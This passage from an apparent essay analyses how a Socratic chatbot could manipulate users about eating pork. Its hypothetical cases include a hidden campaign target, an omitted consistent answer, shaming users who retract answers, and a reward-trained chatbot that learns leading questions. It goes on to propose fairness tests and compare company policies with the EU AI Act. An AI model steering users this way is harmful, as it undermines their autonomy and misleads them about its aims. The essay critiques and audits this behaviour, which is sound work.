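Barnhill's advice works well here. People would object to the hidden-target conversation because they took the chatbot for an impartial questioner. Patricia Greenspan has suggested that manipulation, when it is wrong, violates the terms of the relationship between two people. People don't expect a one-sided case from a moral advisor, and a chatbot with a hidden target takes advantage of that. This is a good reason to object even if one decides not to call it manipulation.

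Manipulation isn't always wrong, either. The encyclopedia discusses a case in which a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. In a milder case, a user who has already given up pork might ask the chatbot to shame them whenever they waver. The chatbot could then use the same reproach as in the embarrassment version, but the user would have chosen it.

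### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Marcia Baron imagines someone apologising for manipulating a friend without meaning to or realising it. The apology sounds strange, and *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) uses it to explain why most philosophers think manipulators must be capable of having intentions. If software has no intentions, it can only be a tool that someone else uses to manipulate people.

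That is a natural description of the hidden-target chatbot, whose operator wrote the target into its instructions. It works less well for a system that learns what to ask. Suppose developers reward a chatbot whenever a user resolves a conflict, and the chatbot tries out two questions about S:

- After "What, if anything, makes dogs different from pigs?", 12 per cent of users resolve the conflict.
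- After "There's no real difference, is there?", 17 per cent do.

The chatbot keeps the leading question. Nobody told it to lead people, and the developers may not know that it does.

The encyclopedia describes several possible verdicts on such systems. Manipulation might never require an intention, or it might always require one, in which case the chatbot doesn't manipulate. The chatbot might manipulate only in a looser sense, or its influence might merely be like manipulation. On Klenk's theory, a system can manipulate if it operates without regard to whether its influence reveals reasons. Or the fault could lie with designers who didn't take enough care to prevent manipulative behaviour.

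It is better to judge the conversation by how it influences the user, and the developers by what they aimed at, what they could have foreseen and what they checked. A conversation can then be manipulative even if nobody is to blame. If manipulation were instead defined by the developers' lack of care, the chatbot would not have manipulated anyone if they had tested it thoroughly and still missed the leading question, even though it would have treated users in exactly the same way. The developers' care is still well worth examining, because outsiders can investigate it.

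Responsibility may also be divided. A developer who rewards a system for changing people's minds is responsible for checking which methods it learns. An operator who adds a hidden target is responsible for that target, even if the underlying model is sound. A developer who makes such targets easy to add and never checks for them shares the blame. Baron's account allows for this kind of fault among people, since she thinks manipulation can consist of wanting someone to do something and being reckless about how one gets them to do it.

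### Five practical tests

The theories disagree about definitions, but each objectionable feature in the three campaign conversations suggests something that a tester can check. The following tests are for a chatbot that presents itself as a fair questioner:

1. It discloses its aim and its rule for choosing conflicts.
2. It offers every consistent answer.
3. It accepts a good reply, whichever conclusion the reply supports.
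4. It raises conflicts that cut against its own leanings.
5. It lets people withdraw earlier answers.

The hidden-target chatbot fails the disclosure test. To pass, it would have to say, "I'm run by a campaign against pork, and I raise this with people who I expect will stop eating it." Users would then know whom they were talking to, and some would leave.

The hidden-option chatbot leaves out a consistent answer, but a chatbot that lists them all can still be unfair. If it says "or you could name a relevant difference" and the user can't think of one, the user doesn't really have that choice. A fair chatbot would therefore suggest the best candidates, such as the long history of dogs as companions, and give the user time to think about them. It should also vary the order of the answers.

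Testers can check whether a chatbot accepts good replies by writing 200 of them. Half would defend eating pork by naming a difference and applying it consistently to pet pigs and strays, and half would give equally careful reasons for giving pork up. Judges who disagree about eating pork should match the two sets for quality. If the chatbot accepts 90 of the replies against eating pork but keeps arguing with 40 of the replies defending it, its responses depend on something other than the quality of the reasons. This test is about as close as an outsider can get to answering Klenk's question of whether the influencer cares about revealing reasons.

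A chatbot can still ask whether companionship is a good enough reason to treat dogs differently. But the user has answered the original challenge, so the chatbot should first say that the user's views are now consistent.

To test a chatbot against its own leanings, testers first need to find out what they are. They could describe D, P and S to it in a hundred fresh conversations and ask which one it would give up. If it nearly always picks P, they would then have it talk to users whose views conflict in a way that counts against giving up P, such as valuing intelligence while poisoning rats. A fair chatbot would raise that conflict about as often as an equally serious one that favors giving up P.

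Letting people withdraw earlier answers removes the pressure in the embarrassment version. The chatbot can say at the start that any answer is provisional, and when a user takes back S, it can ask once what changed their mind. Testers can check this by having simulated users retract an answer halfway through and looking for reproaches from the chatbot. Some people will withdraw answers to avoid an uncomfortable conclusion, which they are entitled to do. A chatbot that stopped them would mostly teach them to be careful about what they admit.

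### Objections to the tests

Disclosure may not make a persuader any less persuasive. When Costello and colleagues warned people that an AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory, it still changed them nearly as much as it did without the warning. But a warning can be worthwhile without weakening a good argument, because it lets people decide whether to have the conversation and whether to look for the other side afterwards. Disclosure fails if most users don't take it in, which testers could check by asking them afterwards who ran the chatbot and what its goal was.

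Openness can also be a way of winning trust. In another of Gorin's cases, someone plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. To make sure the friend will believe it, he spends those months giving sensible advice and sound arguments. He has to leave the country before he can tell the lie, but Gorin thinks he was manipulating his friend all along. A chatbot could likewise be scrupulously fair about white lies and copied music and then steer the user on pork. Testers therefore need to test many subjects over long series of conversations.

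A harder objection is that the test of a chatbot's own leanings needs a neutral list of conflicts, which may not exist. Someone has to decide what counts as a conflict and how to count it. The user's views about eating dogs, pigs, cows, chickens and lambs could be listed as one conflict about meat, or as four, one between dogs and each other animal. A chatbot that picked evenly from the longer list would talk about meat four times as often relative to other topics. Even including S suggests that the similarity between dogs and pigs needs an explanation, which some people would deny.

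There is no complete answer to this, but testers can have a farmer, a vegetarian and somebody with no strong opinion each draw up a list, then publish all three. If a chatbot looks lopsided on every list, its defenders can't blame one person's way of counting. If it looks lopsided only on the farmer's, people can see what the disagreement is about.

Every selection favours something, but that doesn't make every selection acceptable. The encyclopedia answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of Jones, who can't avoid bumping into people in a crowded subway car on his way to a job interview. That doesn't excuse him if he deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door as it closes. Similarly, a questioner has to start somewhere, but this doesn't justify starting wherever the user is most likely to give way.

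### What Anthropic's constitution requires

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents describing how their AI models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is the final authority on the character of its Claude models. It covers the general-access models, but some specialised ones don't fully fit it. Anthropic also warns that Claude may not always live up to it.

A separate summary, also called *Claude's Constitution*, lists "non-manipulative" among its standards of honesty. In the January 2026 text, this means changing people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. The text rules out exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases and creating false impressions through selective emphasis. It also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong.

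These standards rule out the embarrassment and hidden-option conversations fairly clearly. The hidden-target conversation is a less certain case, because businesses that build on Claude may keep their instructions confidential. Claude could presumably decline to reveal a campaign's instructions, but it couldn't claim to be neutral. The warning about influence it wouldn't want to disclose would also apply.

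The constitution generally relies on judgment rather than strict rules. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes Claude's behaviour somewhat less predictable and harder to evaluate. An outsider can't use the constitution to work out how many conflicts Claude should list or how often it should argue against its own leanings.

### What OpenAI's Model Spec requires

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced on 29 October 2026 a new version of the company's rules built around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Another is honesty and transparency, including about what the model is doing.

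*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that applies almost directly to Socratic questioning. If a user might regret a choice on reflection, the model can "surface these considerations and help the user reflect", but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. So a chatbot may point out that D, P and S conflict, but it may not assume that the user will give up P and steer the conversation toward that outcome. This counts against both the hidden target and the hidden option. Shaming someone into keeping an answer doesn't help them choose for themselves either.

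OpenAI had earlier asked its models to avoid steering users with an agenda. But the new guidance on agency is a default, so users can probably change it, for example by asking the model to be hard on them. The company's red lines give the firmest protection against a campaign with a hidden target. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), they include a commitment not to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation, and Mowshowitz reports that the red lines haven't changed. But the company would have to decide whether a hidden target counts as manipulation, and the theories disagree most on that question.

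KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI also says its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. OpenAI doesn't want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society, because they would then be making very broad moral judgments. A model that chooses which moral conflicts millions of people should think about is making a similar judgment, though a less sweeping one.

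### What the EU prohibits

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is law rather than company policy, but it covers much less. It prohibits an AI system only if the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

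Giving up pork is not a significant harm, so the article would probably allow all four conversations. It probably would not allow a chatbot to use the hidden option or the embarrassment to persuade people that consistency required them to stop taking their medicine or give away money they needed for rent. A separate clause protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation, but it also requires significant harm.

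The article sets a stricter standard on intent than most philosophers do. It covers systems that have the objective *or the effect* of distorting people's behaviour, so a company can't defend itself just by saying it didn't mean to. In its non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it to. The Commission also distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

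| Conversation | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec | Article 5 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
| Hidden target | Forbids claiming to be neutral, and treats the secrecy as a warning sign | Conflicts with honesty and human agency, and may cross a red line at scale | Forbids it only if significant harm is likely |
| Hidden option | Forbids it as misleading | Conflicts with helping people choose for themselves | Forbids it only if significant harm is likely |
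| Embarrassment | Forbids it as exploiting a weakness | Conflicts with human agency, unless the user asks for it | Forbids it only if significant harm is likely |

None of the three requires a chatbot to list the conflicts it found but did not raise. A company could follow all of them and still have no record for checking whether its chatbot chooses its questions fairly.
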